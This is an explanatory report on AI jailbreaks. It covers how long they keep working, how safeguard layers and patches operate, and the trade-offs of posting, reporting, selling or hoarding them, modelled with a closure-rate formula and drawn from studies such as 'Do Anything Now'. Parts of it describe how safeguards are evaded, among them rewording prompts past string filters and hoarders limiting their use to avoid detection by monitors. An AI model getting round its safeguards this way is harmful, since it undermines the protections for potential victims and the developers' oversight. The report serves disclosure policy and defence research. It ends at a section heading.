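# Publishing or hoarding AI jailbreaks, and how long they keep working

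## What is a jailbreak, and what can its finder do with it?

A jailbreak is an input to an AI model, or a way of prompting one, that gets the model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text. Their developers want them to refuse some requests, such as those for working ransomware or instructions for making a nerve agent. Jailbreaking is about as old as the public chatbots. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the early example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text from around ChatGPT's launch that users could add to almost any request.

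Whoever finds a jailbreak can post it, report it to the developer, sell it or keep it. The choice affects how long the jailbreak keeps working and how many and what kind of people use it.

A bookshop's website might have a chatbot that is instructed never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. When a customer asks who the murderer is, the bot declines. The customer then asks for a short school quiz on the plot, with an answer key, and the key names the murderer. The customer has found a wording that the rule fails to catch, without breaking into the shop's computers. The exact text of that request is the string. The technique is the idea behind it, which is to ask for the secret as part of another task. The shop can block the string the same afternoon, but another customer could use the same technique by asking for a crossword.

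In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a draft scheme for grading jailbreaks. It does not count tricks that get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the instructions Anthropic gives the model before a conversation starts. Anthropic publishes those instructions, so there is no safeguard to get around.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder kind, which unblocks only requests that are probably innocent. Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, has safeguards that deliberately block many such requests as a safety margin. Anthropic put the best-known Fable 5 jailbreak in this group. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to point out a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to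 write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tried eight other models, several of them older and weaker, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

On that evidence, the jailbreak gave little uplift, meaning that the model helped a person do little more than they could with other available tools. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the US government had already taken the report seriously enough to impose export controls on the model. CNAS noted in late June that the severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute.

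"Universal" has no fixed threshold, so figures that use the word are not always comparable. CNAS requires the same added text to work on many different requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, requires detailed and accurate answers to most questions within one domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse. By that measure, the testers found numerous universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. (Barton-Cooper has reported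 jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.) A zero in such a table means that one search found no jailbreak that met one definition.

The difference matters in practice when a person needs a lot of help. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with the leading developers, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. It keeps producing accurate, harmful answers through the many exchanges that a dangerous project takes, whereas a lesser jailbreak might produce a single toxic remark. Universal jailbreaks are also much harder to find. Anthropic ran a public challenge on an earlier version of its defences, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the defences on the first question, four managed all eight, each spending at least an estimated 33 hours (50 on average).

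Whether a jailbreak works is partly a matter of degree. On seven of the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks scored lower on average for relevant detail than an unguarded model's, though Anthropic attributes much of that gap to contestants moving on as soon as they had passed.

### The safeguards on a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet. Its safeguards are all the measures meant to keep it from giving users harmful help. Developers layer these measures because they expect each one to fail sometimes, a strategy called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as a combination of measures in training, at deployment and afterwards.

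Refusal training is the innermost layer, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. The next layer consists of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or answers as they pass and block those they classify as harmful. Offline monitors check the traffic afterwards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that these monitors can be larger and slower than the classifiers, and so more accurate. However, they cannot retract an answer that has already been sent, and privacy and data-retention rules limit what they can process.

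The outermost layer of defense acts on users. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post, lists disabling a user's account, banning their other accounts, and stopping them from opening new ones. For its newest flagship model, OpenAI also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic lets customers it has vetted use its models without some of the classifiers.

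These layers change at very different speeds. A ban needs only a decision. A classifier takes a little longer. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could often adjust one to close a hole in 1 to 10 days, but expected to need weeks to months if an attack exposed a more basic weakness that required a new kind of defence. Refusal training also tends to be slow, because developers have to change the model and then check that nothing else has gone wrong. The big improvement OpenAI reports at this layer came with a new model. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

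A patch is any change by the developer that stops a known jailbreak working, wholly or mostly. On a hosted model, one patch covers everybody, because every user's request goes through machines that the developer controls or has under contract. The developer can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, when the export controls arrived and it had no quick way to check users' nationality. The model came back on July 1 with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It returned to Anthropic's own services first and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds afterwards, so the patched model did not reach all users at the same time.

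None of this works on an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and existing copies don't change. The classifiers a developer would run beside the model don't run either, unless the person with the copy chooses to run them. That person can also retrain the model slightly until it stops refusing, and then doesn't need a jailbreak.

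How long a jailbreak lasts therefore matters mainly for hosted models. Still, the *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If that gap holds, open-weight models, which no developer can patch, will fairly soon provide some of what hosted models refuse today.

### Post, report, sell or keep

A finder can gain recognition by posting a jailbreak publicly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers publish their findings on X, and that when official channels fail researchers, they go public to get attention, to retaliate, or to force a quick fix. A finder can also choose how much to reveal. CNAS distinguishes openly publishing a technique from openly publishing a prompt. Other people can paste a prompt as it is, but they still have to turn a technique into something that works. Developers can read these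 posts too, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums for jailbreaks.

Private reporting, also called coordinated disclosure, means telling the developer and publishing later or never. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its defences against weapons-related requests, and it calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality one would earn $520 an hour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants from disclosing even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed, unless the company agrees. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays no fee but requires no confidentiality agreement, and the finder may publish once the two sides have agreed on the timing. Finders who report to most other developers may get neither money nor credit, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that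 only Anthropic and OpenAI offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

A finder can sell a jailbreak without involving the developer. Anthropic has its contractors watch black markets for jailbreaks, and it has said it would reconsider its bounties if universal jailbreaks turned out to be worth more than it pays. But any buyer can report the jailbreak to the developer and claim the bounty, so a sale stays secret only if every buyer has a reason to keep quiet, which probably means few buyers.

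Hoarding is keeping a working jailbreak secret, alone or in a small group, to continue using it, which is the only reward. Anthropic argues that few people have much reason to want this, because its classifiers cover a narrow set of subjects and scientists whose legitimate work they block can apply for an exemption. But this implies that the people with the most to gain from a private jailbreak in those subjects will include those who could never pass the vetting, along with some who don't bother to apply.

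Keeping a jailbreak private is also the only choice a finder can reverse. Someone can use a jailbreak for a month, sell it, and post it after losing interest, but they can't make it private again once it is posted. Waiting carries a risk of rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same jailbreak and posts or reports it first.

### What ends, and when

A jailbreak's lifespan is the time from its first working use until it stops working on a given model. The closure rate is the chance per day that a working jailbreak stops working. If the closure rate is a steady 10%, the average lifespan is ten days. The time a jailbreak stays online is a poor measure of its lifespan, because the text can remain on a website for years after the model it targeted has begun to refuse it.

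A jailbreak's exact text, the technique behind it and the user's account can each stop working, often on different days. The text stops working when the safeguards block it. The technique can outlast the text, and it stops working only when the developer's change covers the idea in most of its wordings. Developers therefore try to train classifiers on many variations of a known jailbreak as well as on the original. A ban can end the user's account before either the text or the technique stops working, but the same text still works for everyone else who has it, and for the banned user if they manage to open a new account.

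A single figure for how long a jailbreak works is hard to give, partly because the same prompt can fail for one user and work for another if a developer applies stricter rules to riskier accounts. A jailbreak that has stopped working may also work again on a new model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from its earlier testing to check that its safeguards still covered them. The Fable 5 jailbreak could have been used for at most three days after the model's public release on June 9. It ended because Anthropic withdrew the model, then built the classifier while the public had no access.

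### Why secret jailbreaks are hard to observe

A posted jailbreak has a public date, and anyone can test a week later whether it still works. If the finder hoards it instead, the public doesn't know when it was found or when it stopped working. It comes to light only if the developer catches it or somebody leaks or reports it.

Each of those routes is unreliable. Offline monitoring can detect a jailbreak in use, but the developer may then fix the vulnerability without announcing it. A leak depends on a careless or disloyal member of the group, or on a contractor who happens to be watching the right market. The finder or someone who rediscovers the jailbreak may report it, but a confidentiality agreement can then keep the report from the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say such agreements prevent outsiders from knowing how quickly developers respond, and they want an independent body to publish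 the time to fix for each model. The Fable 5 jailbreak, which its finders did not post, became public knowledge largely because a government reacted to it.

The secret jailbreaks that come to light are a skewed sample, and it is hard to know in which direction. Heavy use and loose sharing get a jailbreak caught early, which would overrepresent short-lived secrets. But monitors have two years to notice a jailbreak that stays secret for two years, which would overrepresent long-lived ones. Jailbreaks that nobody ever notices are missing altogether. In 2025, Anthropic judged that an attacker was unlikely to get lasting help from a private universal jailbreak, because so many other people were searching that the attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters, testers and people who post jailbreaks did. That argument is plausible, but there is no count of secret jailbreaks to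 check it against.

Developers probably also fix some hoarded jailbreaks by accident. Anthropic reports that training its classifiers against one category of jailbreak can protect against entirely different categories. A developer responding to a published jailbreak may therefore block a secret one it never knew about, and only the people keeping it secret could record when it stopped working.

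## How does sharing a jailbreak change how long it works?

Nobody has counted secret jailbreaks, so any comparison of sharing a jailbreak with hoarding it requires assumptions. The formula in this section is an illustration made for this report, and most of its inputs are guesses. It is mainly useful for showing which guesses matter.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014) studied a similar problem with cyber weapons. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, they asked when a government should use a secret way into a rival's computers, given that using it may lead the rival to close it. They defined persistence as the chance that the way in survives another year if unused, and stealth as the chance that it survives if used. The formula below has a counterpart to each, plus a term for posting the jailbreak.

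### A formula for the closure rate

Closure rate = a + p + (d × U)

Here a is the background rate at which new models and rediscovery end a jailbreak that its finder never uses, and p is the extra rate at which the developer sees a public post and fixes what it describes. U is the number of uses per day, and d is the chance that a single use exposes the jailbreak, for instance because a monitor flags the conversation.

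The expected lifespan is 1 divided by the closure rate, and the expected total number of uses is U times the lifespan. When the closure rate is small, it is almost exactly the chance that the jailbreak stops working on a given day. At higher values the two differ, and the rate can exceed 1. For example, a closure rate of 1 means an average lifespan of one day and a 63% chance that the jailbreak fails within the first 24 hours.

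The table sets a at 0.005, so an unused secret jailbreak lasts 200 days on average, and d at 0.0001, so one use in 10,000 reveals it. The ring is a group of twenty people who share a jailbreak only among themselves and each use it five times a day.

| Who has the jailbreak | Uses per day (U) | p | Closure rate | Expected lifespan | Expected total uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hoarder | 5 | 0 | 0.0055 | 182 days | 909 |
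| Ring of twenty | 100 | 0 | 0.015 | 67 days | 6,667 |
| Everyone, after a public post | 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.705 | 1.4 days | 7,092 |
| Everyone, with a faster developer | 5,000 | 1 | 1.505 | 0.7 days | 3,322 |

### Why the shortest life can bring the most uses

With p at 0.2, the posted jailbreak lasts less than a hundredth as long as the lone hoarder's, but it gets almost eight times as much use because 5,000 people have it for a day and a half. Harm comes from uses, so comparing lifespans alone would wrongly make posting look like by far the safest choice.

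Each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the jailbreak, so no group, however large, can expect more than 10,000 uses in total. The lone hoarder can expect only 9% of that maximum, because something unrelated usually ends the jailbreak first. The ring can expect two thirds.

The total can also be written as 1 / (d + (a + p) / U). Since d is the same for the ring and the post, whichever has the lower (a + p) / U produces more uses. The post draws 50 times as much traffic as the ring, so it produces more uses unless its a + p is more than 50 times the ring's background rate of 0.005. The two are equal when p is about 0.245, which means the developer takes about four days on average to find and fix a post. The post produces slightly more uses than the ring if the developer takes five days, and half as many if the developer takes one.

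So the ranking of the ring and the post could easily change. If a were 0.001 instead of 0.005, the post would produce fewer uses than the ring at any p above about 0.05.

The formula also gives a hoarder a reason not to share. A hoarder expects to use the jailbreak 909 times alone, but 333 times as one of twenty users, because the other nineteen people's uses also risk exposing it. Some jailbreakers seem to reason this way. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, reports that users on the chat platform Discord explicitly told others not to pass prompts on to public platforms, to avoid detection.

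How heavily a hoarder should use a jailbreak depends on the purpose. In Axelrod and Iliev's analysis, an attacker for whom every occasion is worth about the same, such as a thief of credit card numbers, does best to use a resource immediately and until it stops working. The closure-rate formula leads to the same conclusion, because with p at zero, more uses per day always means more uses in total. Waiting is better when the stakes are occasionally much higher than usual, and when using the resource is likely to reveal it but an unused resource is likely to keep working. Someone saving a jailbreak for one important day might therefore not use it until then, leaving no traffic for anyone to investigate.

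### The case for publishing

On a hosted model, if posting a jailbreak leads to a patch, the patch also stops anyone who was using the jailbreak secretly. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak, doesn't want to misuse it, and is choosing between posting it and staying silent, without knowing whether a ring of secret users already has it. Suppose also that 1% of public uses are harmful and that all of the ring's uses are.

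With p at 0.2, the post leads to about 7,000 public uses, of which about 70 are harmful. If there is no ring, the post only adds those 70 harmful uses. If there is one, the post also cuts the ring's expected uses from 6,667 to about 140, which prevents about 6,500 harmful uses. Publishing breaks even when the chance that the ring exists is about 1% (70 / 6,500).

The post and the ring produce similar totals, so the result is close to the harmful share of public use. If 5% of public uses were harmful, the ring would need to be about 5% likely. If the developer fixed posts in one day, the original 1% would fall to about 0.5%.

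A 1% chance of a ring is a higher bar than it may sound, because the ring has to have this particular jailbreak, or one so similar that the same patch stops both. Such overlap may be rare. By one benchmark that Axelrod and Iliev cite, other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the software flaws found in two web browsers over three years. Jailbreaks might be easier to rediscover, because anyone can try one by typing. But most people who find the same jailbreak will not form a ring and use it only for harm.

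*Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, by Nizovtsev and Thursby, uses game theory to show that publicly disclosing software flaws can benefit society under certain conditions, partly because individual users can reduce their own expected losses. That benefit mostly disappears with jailbreaks, because the victim of a scam or weapon made with a chatbot's help probably isn't the chatbot's user and couldn't patch it anyway. The case for posting a jailbreak therefore depends almost entirely on how the developer responds.

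### What private reporting changes

A private report can get the same patch without giving the jailbreak to 5,000 people a day. Compared with staying silent, reporting has no downside in this calculation, because any ring using the jailbreak loses it sooner and no new users gain it. Whether reporting is better than posting is harder to judge and depends on how quickly the developer acts on the report.

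| Average time to fix after a private report | Ring's expected remaining uses | Chance of a ring above which posting does better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99 | none |
| 10 days | 870 | about 10% |
| 30 days | 2,069 | about 4% |
| Never | 6,667 | about 1% |

These figures still assume p = 0.2 for the public post, with about 70 harmful public uses and 140 uses by the ring. If the developer fixes private reports in a day, posting is worse than reporting privately, even if the ring certainly exists. If the fix takes ten days, posting is better only if the finder thinks a ring is more than about 10% likely. If the developer ignores the report, the finder again has to choose between posting and staying silent.

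That leaves the finder some influence over the developer. In the model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a public body gives software makers a protected period to release a patch before it discloses the flaw, and the length of that period affects how quickly and how well they patch. A finder could do something similar by reporting a jailbreak and promising to post it after 30 days. Even if the developer does nothing in that time, the ring's expected uses fall from 6,667 to about 2,500. If the deadline makes the developer work faster, the finder may never need to post.

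### Does the closure rate stay constant?

If jailbreaks are closed at a constant rate, a jailbreak's age doesn't affect its chance of lasting another day. Cyberattacks don't seem to follow that pattern. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) gives exact discovery times for 150 attacks, ranging from 10 hours to 6 years with an average of 198 days. Defenders discovered about 23% of them within 20 days, whereas a constant rate with the same average would give about 10%, and a few lasted for years. One likely reason is that some attacks are better hidden than others, so those still undiscovered after a few months are mostly the well-hidden ones.

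Analysts of software risk sometimes use a rate that falls with age. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses one for the risk that attackers exploit a known flaw. At one end of the range it recommends, the daily rate on day 90 is about a tenth of the rate on day 1. This is different from the rate at which jailbreaks are closed, but the same curve can be applied to them. If jailbreaks like the ring's followed it, with the same 67-day average, half would fail within 16 days, compared with 46 at a constant rate, but more would last beyond 200 days. A jailbreak that a ring had already kept for months would then probably have well over 67 days left, and posting it would prevent more harm than the calculation above assumes.

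The chance that one use exposes the jailbreak probably isn't constant either. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), rud.is' commentary on the report of that name, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect harmful projects whose individual requests look innocent. If so, a hundred uses from one account are riskier than a hundred spread over twenty accounts, and the last use of the month is riskier than the first. Developers can also search traffic for jailbreaks they don't yet know about, which would raise d. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use and a system that watches live conversations for new kinds of jailbreak, generates similar examples and retrains the classifier on them.

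Usage also changes over time. In *Do Anything Now*, jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later, though this figure tracks where the text appeared, not whether it still worked. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes a similar pattern in attacks on websites. Hackers often keep an exploit private while there are plenty of vulnerable sites, then sell or publish it when few are left, and less skilled attackers cause a second wave. If the ring of twenty posted its jailbreak after 30 days, the expected total would be about 6,900 uses, but the ring would get only about 2,500 of them and the public would get the rest. A ring that still had plenty of use for its jailbreak would therefore lose a lot by posting it.

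### Do patches work completely?

The formula treats a jailbreak as either working or finished. That would be wrong for ordinary software, where an update protects only the customers who install it, and disclosing the flaw helps hackers work out how to attack the rest. *Network Security*, a paper on the economics of disclosure, focuses on this problem. Hosted models don't have it, but a patch can still fail to stop a jailbreak.

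According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, a researcher told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and the company marked them as resolved. The researcher says one of them still worked, with exactly the same prompts, a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing. This is one person's claim, and it doesn't show whether the patch never worked or stopped working when the model changed. The researcher calls the jailbreak Inception. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, uses the same name for a jailbreak that affected several companies' services. Each company has to patch a jailbreak like that, so reporting it to only one of them leaves it working elsewhere.

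Incomplete patches probably help a ring more than the public. When a developer blocks the jailbreak string, most people who copied it from a post will give up, but a ring may have a member who can reword it. If a patch has a 50% chance of covering the ring's version, the ring has to be twice as likely, about 2%, before posting breaks even.

Defences can also become less effective as jailbreaks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary requests from early 2023. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, cut the misses from 4% to 0.3%. The researchers assumed attackers didn't know about the detector, so a careful ring would probably evade it more often than these figures suggest.

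### Do all uses count equally?

The jailbreak gets a similar number of uses in the ring (6,667) and after the post (7,092), but each member of the ring gets far more help. If the public users also made five requests a day each, there would be 1,000 of them, and each would get about seven uses before the jailbreak failed. Each member of the ring would get 333 uses over more than two months.

The closest published model of this question, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), suggests that how widely a jailbreak spreads matters. It describes a developer trying to stop novices from causing large-scale harm. The developer updates its safeguards against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, bans accounts, and buys jailbreaks on black markets. An attempt at harm takes more than two weeks, and answers beyond three a day don't help a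 novice. Counting at most three answers a day, a member of the ring gets about 200 useful answers and a member of the public about four.

They also simulated a universal jailbreak that appears suddenly and stays available. The risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because people planning harm need time to make progress. In this simulation, a developer that responds within a month is fast enough. But they call the one-month figure arbitrary and describe their approach as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also leave open the case of harms that take only a few days or a few requests, where the number of people a post reaches would matter much more. For longer projects, the risk depends on how likely the jailbreak is to keep working until the project is finished.

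Software gives another reason to count public and secret uses differently. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that attackers never use many of the flaws that have working public attack code, and that many attacks rely on unpublished code. This fits the assumption that a ring's uses are more often harmful than the public's, though it doesn't show by how much.

### Which inputs has anyone measured?

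The background rate, a, is a guess for jailbreaks. Axelrod and Iliev's paper gives a software benchmark, an average of 312 days for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders don't yet know about. That corresponds to a closure rate of about 0.003, not far from 0.005, but the average includes attacks that defenders discovered because they were used. New models don't end every jailbreak. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, a post by a company that pays bounties for jailbreaks, claims that eleven from its private catalogue worked on Claude Fable 5 within hours of its release. The company sells protection against jailbreaks, so it benefits from such findings. The post also calls eleven a low number for a new flagship model, which suggests that earlier flagships inherited more.

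Only partial estimates of p exist. If Anthropic noticed posts immediately, its figure of 1 to 10 days for adjusting a classifier would put p between 0.1 and 1. That range includes 0.245, the value at which the ring and the post produce equally many uses, so it doesn't show which is worse. Clymer and colleagues assume that a hypothetical company makes daily updates, which would correspond to a p of about 1.

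Researchers have measured how often detectors recognise jailbreaks in test data, but d also depends on whether the developer notices the alert and fixes the problem. Only developers could work that out, from their own records. The totals depend heavily on setting d to 0.0001. If d were 0.001, the ring and the post would each produce only about 950 uses.

Piet and colleagues couldn't measure U directly because privacy rules kept them from using real traffic, so they estimated each jailbreak's popularity from votes on a website where people shared them. There is better evidence from software on the direction of the effect. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that fully disclosing a flaw makes attacks spread faster and reach more targets than limited disclosure does.

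The break-even calculation depends most on the share of public uses that are harmful and the chance that a ring exists, and both are guesses. A developer could estimate the harmful share by sampling conversations that contain a posted jailbreak. The chance that a ring exists is harder to estimate, because a developer searching old logs for uses from before the post would find only those that its patch or monitors recognise.

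## How long do posted jailbreaks keep working?

The case for posting a jailbreak depends mostly on p, the extra rate at which a public post leads to a fix. Researchers have tested parts of the fixing process in detail but know much less about how long developers take to fix a jailbreak in practice. Most of the measurements come from 2023, when safeguards were much weaker.

### How a developer fixes a posted jailbreak

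Suppose a customer posts the trick that got the bookshop's chatbot to name the murderer, which was to ask for a school quiz with an answer key. The shop's engineer first has to see the post or hear about it.

The engineer then tries the request on the live chatbot, because many posted jailbreaks don't work well. *Do Anything Now* reports that 79% of the accounts that shared jailbreak prompts did so only once, and that commenters often discussed whether the prompts worked. One failed try is weak evidence that a jailbreak doesn't work, because a model can refuse a request and then answer it a minute later.

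Blocking the exact string would stop only the people who paste it. So the engineer asks another language model to write several hundred requests that use the same idea, such as a crossword, a quiz in French or a quiz about a different novel. The engineer then trains a classifier to distinguish these requests from ordinary customer questions.

The engineer then checks for false refusals, harmless requests that the new classifier blocks. A teacher who wants a quiz on the novel's historical setting should still get one. If the classifier blocks too many such requests, the engineer can make it less strict, but then more jailbreaks get through. Once the balance looks acceptable, the shop installs the classifier on its servers.

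The shop could also retrain the chatbot, but that takes much longer. According to Piet and colleagues, the refusal training in the models people use is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier may therefore fix a posted jailbreak quickly, and the next model may fix it more thoroughly.

### Fixing a technique from one example

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested the middle of this process, from writing the variants to checking for false refusals. They ran six published jailbreak techniques, each against GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. The classifier Llama Guard 2 checked every request before it reached the model. They then gave each defence as little as one successful example of each technique, and had a language model write 1,000 variations on it.

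One test of the updated defences used new jailbreaks built with the same technique. The other used altered versions of the technique that were new to the defences, to imitate attackers who adapt after a fix.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each technique, it cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on the first test and by 93.6% on the second, which used altered attacks. An attack that used to work half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% if altered.

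Another defence used text filters, which block requests that contain certain patterns of characters. These also did well on the first test, cutting jailbreak success more than 15-fold, but they did much worse when the attacker altered the technique, because they mostly blocked particular strings rather than the technique itself.

When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With 1,000 variants per technique, that fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less consistently than adding more variants.

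The researchers measured false refusals on a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the retrained classifier refused only slightly more of them than the original did. They admit that this result probably makes the retrained classifier look a little better than it is. It had trained on that collection and the original most likely had not, so some of its improvement may be specific to that kind of conversation.

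*Rapid Response* measures how many examples a defence needs, not how much time it takes. The researchers assume that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. If one example is enough, most of the delay in practice probably comes from noticing the jailbreak, deciding that it matters and checking that the fix doesn't annoy customers.

Peng and colleagues say their approach works when each failure does little damage, so that the developer can fix the jailbreak before much harm builds up, but would be inadequate where a single answer could do serious harm. They also warn that attackers who know how the system learns could design jailbreaks around it.

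### What have newer classifiers changed?

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to train safeguards without waiting for a jailbreak. The developer writes rules for which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and a language model generates training examples from those rules. To cover a new kind of threat, the developer can change the rules and generate more examples.

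The system has one classifier for requests and another for answers, which checks each answer while the model is still writing it. The second classifier makes a new jailbreak harder to write, because the attacker has to disguise the answer as well as the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, to catch answers whose meaning is clear only in context. A check that uses little compute handles most traffic, and one that uses more runs only on what the first check flags.

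Classifiers like these probably shorten the lifespan of posted jailbreaks mainly by blocking many of them from the start. Those that still work may be harder to fix, since they got past a general defence. This fits Anthropic's expectation that it would take much longer to fix a basic weakness than an ordinary hole.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that flags requests unlike anything in its training. Existing classifiers of the same type blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks they hadn't seen in training. AdaptiveGuard flagged 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and after a median of two updates it blocked all of them, twice as fast as Llama Guard updated in the same way. But the researchers drew these attacks from published techniques, so a truly new one might take longer to block.

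*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* follows a commercial classifier through six updates. Three dealt with jailbreak techniques and three with harmful subjects the classifier had been missing. Each update began only after a threat was confirmed, so the experiment again leaves out the time before confirmation.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) comes closest to linking publication directly to a fix. The system searches public jailbreak collections and new research papers on a schedule set by its operator, such as weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to its defences. Someone who publishes a jailbreak could therefore help to block it without contacting anybody. If the searches are monthly, the next one comes about 15 days, on average, after a jailbreak published on a random day.

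The system also favours popular collections, on the assumption that popularity is a sign of quality. It would probably miss a jailbreak shared only in a small private group, and it might take a while to find one in an obscure public post.

### Did a jailbreak really last 240 days?

*Do Anything Now* collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. That figure is how long the prompt had been online, not how long OpenAI took to patch it.

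The 240 days measure how long the text was online. The researchers measured success separately, on the March 2023 snapshots of the two models. Snapshots are dated versions that OpenAI offers programmers and keeps unchanged while newer versions come out. Researchers use them so that other people can repeat the test. A prompt that works on a March snapshot will keep working there for as long as OpenAI offers it, but it could have stopped working on the current version of ChatGPT long before day 240, or lasted longer.

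The study's other time spans also measure activity. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, with about nine prompts each. The busiest, a Discord account, shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. This could mean that jailbreaking stayed easy, or that old prompts kept failing and needed replacing.

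The researchers also grouped similar prompts into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average, while the larger families averaged 208 days. The family around the original "Do Anything Now" prompt lasted from January 8 to October 11, 2023, and the researchers suspect patches from developers such as OpenAI ended it. They think effective prompts spread further because people have a reason to pass them on. If so, how long a family circulated is some evidence of how well its prompts worked, but it doesn't show when they stopped working.

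### How well did the 2023 prompts hold up?

The study's better evidence comes from a test on three snapshots of GPT-3.5. The researchers used 55 jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest families to ask each snapshot the same set of forbidden questions. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller families.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Questions answered without a jailbreak | Average success, large families | Best prompt, large families | Average success, smaller families |
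|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The first column is high because the set includes questions about subjects such as political lobbying and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 often answered anyway.

Jailbreak success hardly changed between March and June, then fell by about 85% between June and November. Six of the eleven large families were already circulating before March, so many public jailbreaks seem to have worked on OpenAI's model for more than three months. Most of them then failed in a single new version. A constant closure rate describes this badly, because old and new jailbreaks tend to stop working on the same day when the fix comes with a new model.

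By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than the same question asked directly. It even refused to add one and one when the sum came with a jailbreak prompt. The researchers infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreak text itself.

That safeguard was fairly easy to get around. Lightly rewording the prompts raised their average success rate from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, usually in fewer than ten tries. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Many of the exact prompts had stopped working by November, but their techniques still worked. Three of the less common prompts still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

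The fall in the large families' average success also gives a crude estimate of the closure rate. If it had happened steadily over the 250 days from March to November, the rate would have been about 0.0076 a day, which implies an average lifespan of 132 days. The public post in the formula's example lasted 1.4 days. At 5,000 uses a day, a jailbreak would get about 7,000 uses in 1.4 days and 660,000 in 132 days.

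The 132-day estimate is rough. The fall wasn't steady, and it's unclear when between June and November OpenAI developed the new safeguard. The company may also have blocked some of these prompts earlier on the ChatGPT website, with measures that didn't apply to the snapshots. Still, the estimate suggests that the 1.4-day lifespan, which assumed a developer that watched for jailbreaks and acted on them, was too optimistic for 2023.

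### Do newer versions always block more?

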